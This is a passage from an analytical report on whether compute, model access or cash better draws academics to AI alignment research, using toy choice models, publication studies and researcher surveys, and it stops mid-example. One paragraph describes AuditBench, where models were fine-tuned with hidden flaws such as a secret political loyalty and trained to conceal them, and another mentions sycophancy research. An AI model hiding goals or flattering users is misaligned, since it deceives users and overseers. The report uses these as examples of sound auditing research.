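# Compute and model access as incentives in machine learning research: whether they move topics better than money

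## How access enters the choice of a research topic

Besides salaries and ideas, machine learning research requires computing power and often trained models to study. Universities have much less of both than the large AI companies do. Giving academics access to them changes which projects they can carry out, and may change which projects they choose.

That possibility interests people who want more academics to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. A funder with this aim and a fixed budget could give researchers cash, computing time, or credits for querying a company's model. It could also pay for a model that anyone can download and examine internally. The funder needs to know which option would bring the most academics to alignment topics.

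Some funders offer both money and access. The UK AI Security Institute's *Alignment Project*, a fund launched in 2025 with backing from governments, companies and philanthropists, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the fund could add cloud computing and model credits to the cash. It has since closed to applications.

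### Computing power and models

Most AI research runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a US congressional commission's guide for lay readers, explains that these chips can do a great many calculations at the same time, unlike an ordinary computer processor. Universities and cloud companies usually ration or sell them by the GPU-hour, which is one GPU running for one hour. "Compute" in this field means processing capacity in general.

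GPU-hours measure how long the chips ran. To measure how much calculation they did, researchers count floating point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. (Papers often write FLOPS for both the amount of calculation and the speed of the hardware. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) keeps FLOPS for operations per second, which avoids a lot of confusion.) The conversion in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) is:

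FLOP = running time in seconds × number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Five GPUs running for two days make 10 GPU-days, or 240 GPU-hours. Assume each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations per second, a round figure that is roughly right for recent data-centre chips. Utilisation is the share of that peak the hardware reaches in practice, and 30% is often a reasonable guess. The total is then 172,800 seconds × 5 × 10^15 × 0.3, or roughly 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, and 10^26 is nearly 400,000 times the five-GPU total.

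A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, most of them called weights. Training sets the weights by running examples through the model and repeatedly adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on extra data to suit it to some purpose. Inference is running the model, without changing its weights, to turn an input into an output. Training a large model from scratch needs by far the most compute. Many academic projects only fine-tune or run a model that somebody else has trained.

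Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models, though often without the training data or code. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and offer access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a researcher's program send the model a prompt and receive a response. The developer usually charges by the token, a unit of text about the size of a word or part of a word. API credits are prepaid use of the API.

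Compute, weights and APIs are all forms of access, meaning what a researcher can use besides money, but they are imperfect substitutes for each other. Downloaded weights are useless without a machine to run them on. The open models that researchers commonly use have between 7 and 70 billion parameters (the weights and the model's other learned numbers), and Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, say these models need a single GPU or a small cluster. API users need no GPU because the developer does the computing, but they see little of the model's internal workings. Often they get only the output text, though some APIs also return probabilities for it. With open weights a researcher can inspect every internal state, but some questions require more. To find out how a piece of training data shaped a model's behaviour, for instance, she may need the data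 itself or copies of the model saved partway through training, as *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out.

### What counts as an alignment topic

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Alignment topics are therefore those about how to give systems that propensity and how to check whether they have it. They include interpretability, the attempt to understand a model's inner workings, and methods for overseeing AI systems and testing their safety.

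Some of this work is very hard to do without weights. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open-weight models to give each a hidden flaw, such as a secret political loyalty, and then trained the models not to disclose it. Because the team planted the flaws, it could score methods of finding them against a known answer. The team had to alter weights to build the test models, and several of the search methods use a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output.

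*Latent Introspection* (2026) studies whether a model can detect a concept that researchers have injected into its internal processing. This work also required more access than an ordinary API provides, although it used only inference on open-weight models. The whole project took about 600 GPU-hours, which would cost £1,200 at an assumed rental price of £2 per GPU-hour. Roughly a fifth of that time went into the final experiments, and the rest went into preliminary runs and designs that the researchers dropped. Not every alignment project needs a supercomputer, and a funder that thinks only of the largest training runs will misjudge what many academics lack.

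Other topics require only prompting. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter or agree with its user when it should not. They took posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and sent them to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek through both APIs and the ordinary chat sites. They collected 57,000 responses without needing access to the models' weights.

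None of these techniques is specific to alignment, which is a problem for a funder. Miller and colleagues distinguish how a researcher uses a model from the purpose she uses it for. One laboratory might fine-tune a model to plant a flaw and see whether auditors can find it, while another fine-tunes the same model to write better code. The second laboratory is working on a capabilities topic, one that aims to make models more able, but both need the same weights and GPUs, so cheap fine-tuning doesn't favour either one.

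The line between the two kinds of topic is also blurry. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its outputs as the reward signal, helps align the model's behaviour with what people want and also makes it a better product. Anyone counting alignment papers has to decide whether to include such work, and the count may depend heavily on that decision.

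### A rule for choosing a topic

A simple rule helps to show how access could change a researcher's mind. She has a present topic with some net value to her. She moves to another topic, j, if

value of j − cost of access for j − switching cost > net value of the present topic

and if several topics pass this test, she takes the one with the largest left-hand side.

"Value" here is value to the researcher, which comes from her interest in the problem, her chances of publishing and the jobs it might lead to. The rule includes benefits to the funder or the public only if she cares about them. The cost of access includes the price of compute, the weeks spent in a queue for a shared cluster and the effort of getting unfamiliar software to run. If a developer refuses to release weights at any price, the access cost of a topic that needs them is effectively infinite. The switching cost is what she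 loses in time, skill and reputation by changing topic. This may be almost nothing for a first-year doctoral student but a lot for a professor who has worked on one problem for twenty years. Funders rarely pay for switching directly. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, wrote that he knew of no grant whose objective was just to let scientists change the focus of their laboratory.

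Suppose, purely for illustration, that a researcher's present topic is worth 10 to her and needs no special access. An interpretability topic is worth 14, but getting access would subtract 6 and switching would subtract 1. That leaves 7, so she stays with her present topic. If a funder then gives her free compute, the deduction for access falls to 2, since she still has to learn to run large models. The interpretability topic is now worth 11 after both deductions, so she would switch.

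But she could also choose a capabilities topic, which is worth 15 to her and has the same costs. Its net value was 8 before the gift, when it did not interest her either, and is 12 after it.

| Topic | Value to her | Switching cost | Access cost before | Net value before | Access cost with free compute | Net value with free compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present topic | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
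| Interpretability | 14 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 11 |
| Capabilities | 15 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 12 |

So she takes the free compute and switches to capabilities, which is not the change the funder wanted. Whatever the numbers, a gift that cuts the access cost of two new topics by the same amount cannot change which of the two she prefers. It can only make one or both of them better than staying with her current topic.

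A smaller gift would not have helped. She leaves her present topic for interpretability only if access costs her less than 3, but she leaves it for capabilities once access costs less than 4. As compute gets cheaper, the topic the funder did not want therefore becomes attractive first. Cutting her access cost from 6 to 5 would not have changed her topic, and a funder who ran that small trial might wrongly conclude that compute has no influence on topics.

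The result changes if her present topic also runs on GPUs. Suppose it is worth 14 to her and has an access cost of 4, still a net value of 10. If free compute cuts that cost to 1, staying is worth 13, more than either alternative. She then keeps her topic and gets better equipment, which may well be good for science but doesn't advance the funder's aim.

The form of access also matters. API credits would not help the researcher in the table, because she needs GPUs and access to the model's internals, and credits provide neither. Newly released weights would help her only if weights were what she lacked. Cash could buy the same compute, but she could also spend it on an assistant for her current topic.

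The example assumes that she prefers capabilities research, and plenty of academics may feel the opposite. A researcher who expects a company with far more compute to beat her to any capabilities result could reasonably put its value at 12 instead of 15. Free compute would then bring that topic to only 9, and she would choose interpretability. The rule cannot determine which case is more common, but it does show that the result depends on how researchers rank the topics that access opens up, which a funder cannot infer from the price of a GPU.

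The funder can also restrict the free compute to interpretability. That topic's value to her then rises to 11 while capabilities stays at 8, so she chooses interpretability, as the funder hoped. Such support is topic-tied, whereas compute she may use on any topic is input-tied. Topic-tied support creates a risk of relabelling, where she describes unchanged work in the funder's terms to qualify. If her present topic runs on GPUs, honest interpretability work would be worth 11 to her and her old topic under a new title 13, so she has a reason to relabel unless somebody checks.

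### What would count as an answer

In the table, access changes what researchers study but does not shift it toward alignment. The funder's problem involves both questions, and people easily confuse them.

An example with invented numbers shows that many more researchers can change topic than the compute brings to alignment. A funder spends £3 million on compute for 100 academics, none of whom works on alignment. Two years later, 30 have changed topic, eight of them to alignment. In a similar group of 100 who received nothing, five moved to alignment, perhaps because the subject had become fashionable. The compute therefore brought three extra people to alignment, at £1 million each. If two of the eight had merely relabelled their old work, the compute brought only one extra person.

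Suppose the same £3 million in cash, given to a third such group, had led only 15 people to change topic but had brought six extra people to alignment. Compute would then be the stronger influence on topics, but cash would be the better buy for this funder. Answering the opening question therefore requires comparing how much alignment research each form of support produces, for equal cost, that would not otherwise have happened. The comparison should also subtract any researchers whom cheap compute drew away from alignment.

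## How far academic access has fallen behind industry

In the early 2010s, academics built most of the machine learning models that used unusually large amounts of compute. Companies now build nearly all of them. As this compute divide opened, the topics that industry and universities publish on also diverged, though it is harder to show that the divide caused the divergence.

### Who builds the large models

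*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) traces the shift from academia to industry through 650 notable models, defined as those that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or were among the most cited of their period. It classes a model as large-scale if it was in the top quarter for compute use compared with other models of its time. Academic labs produced about 65% of these large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, industry-only teams accounted for about 81%. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, 16 came from companies alone and one from academics alone.

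The gap has not closed since. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI found none that originated in academia. According to Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, a 2023 *Science* article by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that industry's models were on average 29 times larger than academia's, measured by parameters rather than compute.

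Counts of notable models probably make the gap look wider than it is in everyday research. Advancing the state of the art often takes a lot of compute, so the definition of "notable" favours whoever has it, and most academics never try to build such a model anyway. Ordinary conference papers are a better guide. Besiroglu and colleagues compared the hardware that authors reported at the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Teams with an industry author had hardware about five times as powerful as other teams had, and around 30% of industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics. (It is unclear how many papers this rests on. The caption to the chart gives 2,333, while the methods section describes a random sample of 519.)

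### What academics have to work with

Allen and Taufer also repeat two figures from a small survey that Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues ran in April 2024 for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). A typical academic researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The survey recruited by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic Slack channels, and 50 researchers at 35 institutions replied, most of them doctoral students. Respondents could typically keep their four GPUs for days, while some of the better-equipped could keep four for weeks or use 8 to 16 for days.

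The 85% figure sounds worse than it is, because universities tend to own their machines, which is cheaper than renting. A machine with eight A100s, a common data-centre GPU, cost less than $200,000 at the time, while reserving the equivalent from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. So an academic without a cloud budget may still have access to a decent university cluster. But access varies widely. One respondent worked at an American liberal arts college that had only four gaming cards in a desktop computer, while another expected Swiss universities to share 10,000 of the newest data-centre GPUs. With differences that large, fifty volunteers are too few to give a reliable average.

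Khandelwal and colleagues estimated how long pre-training (training a model from scratch) would take by timing short stretches and extrapolating to whole runs. Their main example was Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, which its developers trained on 64 GPUs in three days. On four A100 GPUs, the same training would take 41 days with default software settings and 18 days with the best settings the team found. The 6.9-billion-parameter version would take 170 days on four A100s and nearly 20 years on two RTX 3090s, the gaming cards that many academics rely on.

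Work on already trained models is far more manageable. *Latent Introspection*, which studied concepts injected into open models, used 600 GPU-hours, or just over six days on four GPUs. Most of the survey's respondents already did this sort of work: between 70% and 80% used GPUs for tasks such as fine-tuning, inference and training small models, and 57% used them to analyse models. Only 17% pre-trained any models, all with fewer than a billion parameters. Having only four GPUs therefore slows research on many alignment topics but doesn't prevent it, although projects that must train large models from scratch are out of reach.

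Published papers report a similar amount of hardware. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected 13,921 papers from the three leading conferences in natural language processing (NLP). They used a language model to extract the GPUs each paper named, then multiplied the number of GPUs in the largest setup by the peak speed of each. The median rose nearly fourteenfold, from about 91 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) in 2020 to 1,248 in 2025. An A100 has a peak speed of about 310 TFLOP/s, so the median paper in 2025 used the equivalent of four A100s.

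This median includes papers from companies, which tend to have more capacity. Chen and colleagues compared papers on the same topic, in the same year and at the same conference, and found that those with an industry author reported 84.8% more capacity. This gap is much smaller than the fivefold one at NeurIPS, likely because the NeurIPS figure compares averages, which a few enormous setups can pull up, and does not hold topic constant. If companies cluster in the topics that need the most hardware, comparing within topics removes part of the gap.

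Capacity is also very unequal. From 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most hardware accounted for 84% to 90% of all reported capacity each year, but only 27% to 32% of the citations. After adjusting for factors such as team size, Chen and colleagues found that ten times the capacity was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation rank among papers on the same topic from the same year. An academic with modest hardware can evidently still write an influential paper. But because the ranking compares papers within a topic, it doesn't show whether moving to a topic that needs more compute would bring more citations.

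Self-reported hardware has serious limits as a measure of access:

- Only 38.5% of the papers gave both the type and the number of GPUs. That share rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025, so the early figures rest on a small and possibly unusual group.
- Peak capacity leaves out time. Eight A100s may have run for an afternoon or for three months, and when Chen and colleagues checked 240 papers by hand, only 92 contained any clue about how much computing the authors had done.
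- A team that queries a closed model through an API may have no GPU to report, however much computing its project used. As more researchers work this way, GPU counts describe less of what they can do.

### How topics sorted by compute

Besiroglu and colleagues tested whether academics lost ground in the topics where compute became more important. They took the 25 largest machine learning subfields, about 1.2 million papers in total, from OpenAlex, an open database of publications. For each subfield, they measured how much more often compute-related words appeared in abstracts in 2021 than in 2012, and how the share of papers by academic-only teams changed. Their word list included "GPU", "billion" and "parallelism", but also vaguer terms such as "size", "costs" and "months".

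A 10% rise in compute words went with a 1.73% fall in the academic-only share, according to the paper's text, though the slope of the line in the accompanying chart implies about 1.2 percentage points. The fall was steeper in language modelling, at 2.76%. The relationship is modest by either overall figure. Even a 30% rise would go with a fall of only about four or five points, whereas academia's share of large-scale models fell by about 55 points. Academics almost completely stopped building large models, but they lost far less ground in most subfields.

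In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) examined which universities had lost ground, using 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. They treated the 2012 ImageNet contest, an image-recognition competition, as a sudden shock to the field. A neural network trained on GPUs won by a margin that surprised most observers, and researchers soon took up deep learning, the family of methods it used. Ten of the conferences were in areas of AI that deep learning transformed, and the other 47 covered subjects it had affected much less, such as software engineering and mobile computing.

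To estimate what would have happened without the shock, Ahmed and Wahed used generalised synthetic control. For each AI conference, this method combines other conferences into an artificial one that matches the real conference's record before 2012. The difference between the two after 2012 is the estimated effect. Ahmed and Wahed counted papers in two ways. In the simple count, a group gets one point for any paper with at least one of its members among the authors. In the weighted count, each paper's authors share one point.

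| Group | Simple count | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44 | +22 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 | +18 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | no clear change | −6 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | no clear change | −6 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 | −12 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 | −7 |

*Estimated change in papers per AI conference per year after 2012, from Ahmed and Wahed, using the QS world university rankings.*

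Only universities ranked below 200 declined on the simple count, but every group below the top 50 declined on the weighted count. Universities ranked between 50 and 200 still appeared on about as many papers as expected, but they supplied a smaller share of the authors. The estimates hold the size of each conference constant, so a group with a negative estimate may have published more AI papers than before but grown more slowly than the conference.

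The method passed some sensible checks. Ahmed and Wahed found no effect when they applied it to software engineering conferences, or when they pretended that the shock had come in 2009. They also compared the words in abstracts at AAAI, a general AI conference, from 2012 to 2018. Companies wrote more about deep learning than either group of universities. Universities ranked 301 to 500 wrote more about computational cost and about older methods such as support vector machines, which usually run well without a GPU.

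Liang and Yu, in *Tracing Research Inequality in NLP*, found a similar split in papers from 2010 to 2022. They scored each topic by how much its share of papers had grown compared with earlier years. Teams from well-resourced institutions were more likely to work on rising topics such as language models and text generation, while other teams concentrated on declining ones such as grammar correction and parsing. But their measure of resources is weak. They had spending figures only for American universities, so they trained a model to predict spending from publication records and applied it to every institution. The model explained only about 41% of the variation in spending among institutions held out for testing. Publication and citation counts were among its most important inputs, so the measure partly reflects past success, and successful groups might move to rising topics early regardless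 of their hardware.

The split has lasted into the 2020s. In Chen and colleagues' data, papers on language-model agents, code models and language modelling report the most hardware, and papers on syntax, sentiment analysis and discourse report the least.

None of these results shows that academics moved away from alignment. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grouped more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences by topic. Between 2020 and 2025, safety and robustness grew faster than any other topic, while machine translation levelled off. The compute divide evidently did not stop safety research from growing. But these totals combine companies with universities, and they don't show how much more safety research academics would have done with better access.

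### Other explanations for the sorting

Limited compute clearly keeps academics from working on some topics. An academic with four GPUs, for example, cannot train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. For most topics the cause is less clear, because several other processes would produce the same pattern in the publication record.

Companies may have entered the topics where more compute brings better products. The academic share of those topics would then fall even if no academic left. The regression by Besiroglu and colleagues is especially vulnerable to this problem because it counts compute words in all of a topic's papers, including those by companies. These words became 33.0% more common in industry abstracts and 17.8% more common in academic ones. More company papers could therefore raise the measure of compute and lower the academic share, even if neither change caused the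 other.

Researchers also moved to industry. Roughly 70% of new AI PhDs took industry jobs in the early 2020s, up from 20% two decades earlier, according to Eastwood. Large companies hired 180 professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, according to a count cited by Ahmed and Wahed. A professor who takes her research on language models to Google lowers the academic share of that topic without changing what she studies. Better hardware and salaries may both have been part of the attraction.

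The academic share of a topic's researchers can fall sharply even when few people change topic. Suppose, as an invented example, that a topic has 80 academic researchers and 20 in industry, an academic share of 80%. Ten years later, 15 of the academics have joined companies and kept the topic, five have stayed in universities and dropped it, and companies have hired 55 newcomers to work on it. The topic now has 60 academics and 90 industry researchers, so the academic share has halved to 40%. Only five people changed topic, and if they had kept working on it, the share would still have fallen to 42%.

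Academics may also prefer other questions. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that a small improvement in a well-explored area can be worth a lot to a company, while academics look for novelty and often need less compute to find it. Preference is unlikely to be the full explanation, since most of the academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey wanted to run more expensive experiments than they could. But they may have wanted those experiments for the topics they were already studying.

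Ahmed and Wahed's design addresses some of these problems by comparing numbers of papers with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. But it can't isolate the effect of compute, because the ImageNet result also made large datasets and trained people more valuable and made AI look profitable. Alex Krizhevsky, who built the winning network with two colleagues, recalled that offers to buy their work came very quickly. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* attributes the companies' lead to a combination of data, computing power and people.

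Ahmed and Wahed tried to isolate the effect of compute by adding a yearly estimate of how much the best-known models used. When this estimate rose, companies gained the most papers and lower-ranked universities lost some. But the estimate has only one value per year for the whole field, so anything else that rose steeply after 2012, such as salaries or investment, would probably have given a similar result.

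The success of the top 50 universities is hard to explain by compute alone. Like other universities, they had much less compute than the large companies, yet they gained almost as many papers. Many of the extra papers had company co-authors. The number of papers that top-50 universities wrote with companies rose by about 26 per conference per year, compared with about four for universities ranked 301 to 500. Elite academics may have got compute through their co-authors, or companies may have sought out the strongest researchers, who would have done well anyway.

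Data that followed individual researchers instead of topic shares could separate these explanations. Recording each person's employer and topics every year would show how much of the academic decline came from people who changed employer, people who changed topic and newcomers in industry. The records should include preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for a journal or conference. Otherwise a researcher whose papers the top conferences reject would seem to have abandoned her topic.

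Preference is harder to rule out, because researchers who already want to train large models will look for universities with good clusters. Ruling it out requires data on a change in access that the researchers' own interests didn't cause. For example, one could compare applicants who narrowly won computing time with those who narrowly missed it. If a lack of compute was holding them back, the two groups' topics should diverge over the next few years, but if they were already studying what they wanted, their topics should stay much the same. The award must also consist only of compute, because an added engineer or salary could explain any effect.

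## Finding out what holds a researcher back

A researcher can use free compute only if she has everything else her project needs. Suppose, for illustration, that a certain kind of project takes 5,000 GPU-hours and six months of an engineer's time. The number of these projects that a laboratory can complete in a year is then

projects = the smaller of (GPU-hours ÷ 5,000) and (engineer-months ÷ 6)

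A laboratory with 20,000 GPU-hours and one full-time engineer has enough compute for four projects but enough engineering for only two, so it completes two. Doubling its GPU-hours would not raise that number, but hiring a second engineer would double it. Engineering is this laboratory's binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits its output.

One input can partly replace another. In tests by Khandelwal and colleagues, better software settings cut a training run from 41 days to 18, so a good engineer can make up for some missing GPUs. But substitution is limited, and even a very generous gift can go unused if another input is missing.

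A commenter on *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?*, a forum post about setting up a shared cluster for alignment groups, reports that Google's TPU Research Cloud gave researchers free time on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, but did not cover the other cloud services that a job needs. According to the commenter, these services cost $500 a month or less, but many people couldn't find the money, even to unlock more than $50,000 a month of TPU time. This is one person's account, but if it is right, a few hundred dollars a month in cash would have helped those researchers more than additional free TPU time.

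### What AI researchers said in 2022

The simplest way to find out what holds researchers back is to ask them. In mid-2022 CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers in the United States about compute, data and talent. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) analysed the answers in *Resource Democratization*.

The team's list held 27,172 authors who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021 while at an American institution. To hear from more people in industry, the team added 3,894 whom it had found mostly through their LinkedIn profiles. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, which together amount to less than 2% of the list. Two-thirds of the complete responses came from academics. (Another 47 responses came in through the team's own networks, and including them did not change the main results.)

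About 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant project of the previous five years. By comparison, 52% said the same of large amounts of compute and 51% of unique data. When asked what they would do first if the budget of their current project doubled, 52% said they would hire researchers or engineers, about a fifth said they would buy compute, and a similar share said they would collect or clean data.

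Gelles and colleagues also asked how often in the past two years a shortage had made respondents revise, abandon or reject a project. Lack of compute had led 76% to revise a project at least sometimes. Respondents rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people, but 57% had still rejected at least one for lack of compute.

Academics reported about as many GPU-hours as industry researchers for their most compute-intensive projects, although an hour on an old GPU counts the same as an hour on a new one. They were more likely to say that their needs had outgrown their access, but not significantly more worried about the next decade. Heavy compute users, especially academics, worried most. In CSET's 2023 report on the survey, Musser and colleagues therefore warned that handing out large-scale compute might widen inequalities in its use. It might also do little to change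 research topics, since heavy users have already chosen work that needs GPUs.

The 90% figure is weak evidence of a shortage, because almost every project depends on skilled people and a laboratory may already have plenty of them. The doubled-budget question is better because it asks what respondents would buy next. But 82% of the academics used their institutions' on-site hardware, which was often already paid for, so they may not have thought of compute as something to buy. The question also concerns a project they had already chosen.

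The answers are also old. Respondents expected better algorithms to matter more over the next decade and compute to matter less, but ChatGPT came out a few months later and many researchers turned to large models.

### What finished papers show

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines research on foundation models, which are large models, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many uses. At the conferences the team studied, papers about these models grew from 2% of accepted papers in 2022 to 35% in 2024.

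The team collected 6,517 foundation model papers from 2022 to 2024. Of these, 5,889 were accepted at one of eight leading conferences, and the rest were rejected by or withdrawn from ICLR, one of the eight. The team used a language model to extract details of hardware and funding. Most papers leave these details out, and only 16.5% gave the number of GPUs, so the team also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers.

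Accepted papers typically used four GPUs and had five authors. Only pre-training work used significantly more compute. The team found no strong link between the amount of compute and whether the senior author worked in a university or a company, although other studies found large gaps between industry and academia. Because so many papers omitted their hardware, it would be unwise to conclude that the gap has closed.

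Hao and colleagues then compared compute with output and citations. The number of GPUs had no consistent relationship with how many papers an institution produced. Total computing speed, which also reflects the quality of the GPUs, had a clearer positive relationship with output, mainly among companies. Citations were modestly related to the number of GPUs and more strongly to speed, broadly in line with the modest advantage that Chen and colleagues found in NLP. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of hardware, because better-equipped institutions may also have better-known researchers and larger networks.

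The evidence on acceptance is weaker than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction links greater GPU access to higher acceptance rates at eight conferences, but only ICLR releases its rejected papers. At ICLR, rejected papers used fewer GPUs on average than accepted ones, though the two distributions were very similar.

The two surveys are hard to compare. CSET sampled researchers across AI in one country, including people in robotics and computer vision, and asked what had limited them. Hao and colleagues recruited through university mailing lists and social media, offered a $20 gift card, and accepted only completed foundation-model papers that were already online. Their questionnaire covers what each paper used, how long it took and what it cost, but not what the authors lacked.

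The sample leaves out researchers who gave up on a project for lack of GPUs, because they had no paper to report. Projects in the sample typically used four GPUs, which could be because four are enough for most good ideas or because ideas that need forty rarely become papers. Among authors whose papers also gave a GPU count, 46% reported using more than the paper stated, and some explained that they had run experiments left out of the final version.

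### What safety researchers say they lack

No published survey seems to ask alignment researchers to rank compute against staff, data, time and access to models. The closest recent one, *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), covers only research with human participants, such as experiments on whether an AI system manipulates its users. It asked 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, recruited mainly through a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, what kept them from doing such studies.

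On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), respondents rated lack of time 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, lack of participants 1.8 and lack of collaborators 1.7. The 32 technical researchers gave similar answers. Compute was not among the options, which is reasonable because these studies need little of it. One interviewee had a complete proposal for a $300,000 study but lost a major grant and could not run it, and GPUs would not have helped. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000.

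Supervision may be scarce too. For *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It concluded that technical safety organisations lack senior people who can supervise junior ones, even where there is money to hire. The piece summarises impressions, and it describes safety organisations more than university departments. If it is right, though, an established professor who moves to alignment is valuable for the students she can supervise as well as for her own papers.

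Time is a common complaint outside safety research as well. Allen and Taufer argue that applying for grants and administering them takes hours that academics at universities with few support staff can least spare. If a compute grant requires a long proposal and quarterly reports, a researcher who is short of time may sensibly decide not to apply, and the funder may then conclude that she didn't need compute.

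### Researchers who have already adapted

A more basic problem with all surveys of this kind is that people who could not get compute may have moved years ago to topics that need little, and would now truthfully report no shortage. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) described researchers without large-scale compute as "constrained to focus on different problems". One of CSET's respondents would have loved more resources but was "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things".

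An invented example shows how large the error could be. Of 100 researchers, 50 would like to study large models. Only 20 can get the GPUs, so the other 30 choose topics that need hardly any. A survey then asks all 100 whether a lack of compute limits their work. Ten of the 20 say yes and everybody else says no, including the 30 who chose other topics. The survey puts the share of constrained researchers at 10%, but a lack of compute has limited or redirected 40%.

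In terms of the rule for choosing a topic, the survey captures the cost of access for a researcher's present topic but not for topics she turned down. Such a survey would show heavy users worried and light users content, as Gelles and colleagues found. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) contains a similar hint. Researchers at small companies were among those with the fewest GPUs, yet they seemed to have the least trouble running their experiments. Perhaps they had picked experiments to suit their machines.

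Gelles and Kinoshita accept much of this. In an AIhub interview, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), they said that academics without much compute had settled into subfields and projects that don't require it. But they also said that academics are less concerned about compute than policymakers think, and that more compute could still help the next set of researchers.

That reply is discouraging for a funder who hopes to get established academics to change topics. A professor who has adapted to a lack of GPUs has built her reputation and her students' projects around other questions, and free GPUs don't remove the difficulty of switching. Doctoral students who haven't chosen a topic may be easier to influence, but a survey of published authors reaches few of them.

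The survey did cover rejected projects, so it captured some decisions respondents made before any work began. Selection also affects every input, not just compute. People who cannot hire engineers presumably avoid topics that need them, so selection alone doesn't explain why talent came out ahead of compute.

I would not put much weight on either point.

The question about rejected projects covered only two years, and a researcher who gave up on large models in 2017 may no longer think of such projects. Researchers may also be more likely to rule out a topic in advance for lack of compute than for lack of talent. A researcher knows her GPU quota before she picks a topic, but she may be halfway through a project before she discovers that she can't find a good engineer. The survey would then record talent shortages as abandoned projects but miss compute shortages, which would affect the choice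 of topic instead.

Better questions could reveal how much of this has happened:

- Which project would you most like to do that you have never begun, and what stopped you?
- Which topics have you left, and would you have stayed with better resources?
- What do you advise your students not to attempt?
- If you had the missing input for three years, which of your present projects would you drop?

Bo and colleagues similarly compared how often researchers used human studies with how much they would value doing so. The value score was higher in every discipline. But researchers can say they would value something without giving anything up for it, so the question about dropping a current project is important. A researcher who would drop nothing probably wants the input for the work she already does.

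### A short diagnosis

A funder who is considering a particular laboratory can do better than a survey, because it can check the answers. Five steps should be enough, and they may take no more than an hour or two of the researcher's time:

1. Before mentioning what is on offer, ask for the best project the laboratory has not begun. Applicants who know that the funder gives compute have an obvious reason to say they lack it.
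2. List what the project needs and what the laboratory has to spare, using records where possible: cluster logs, unfilled vacancies, refused requests for access to a model.
3. Suppose the largest shortage away and ask what would stop the project next. Repeat until nothing would.
4. Ask what else the laboratory would do with the same support, and whether that work is on alignment.
5. If doubt remains, offer a choice between forms of support that cost the funder the same, or run a trial.

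Cash is best left out of that choice because people may prefer it for its flexibility, whatever they are short of. Grant funding was the most popular form of government help in the CSET survey, where 325 respondents chose it and 268 chose compute. A trial also has to be large enough for the researcher to carry out the project.

### Three laboratories

Three invented laboratories, each with an alignment project it has not begun, show how the answers can differ.

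The *interpretability laboratory* wants to plant hidden flaws in open-weight models and compare ways of finding them. Its code already works on a small model, but the full project needs 20,000 GPU-hours within six months. The laboratory's four GPUs provide about 17,500 hours in that time, and current work uses three-quarters of those, leaving about 4,400. An engineer who made the code twice as fast would reduce the need to 10,000, still far more than the laboratory has. Without faster code, the laboratory is short about 15,600 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly £31,000 to rent at £2 each. It could start the project with either a compute grant or cash to rent GPUs. A much larger grant would not lead to another project, because the students would have no time for it.

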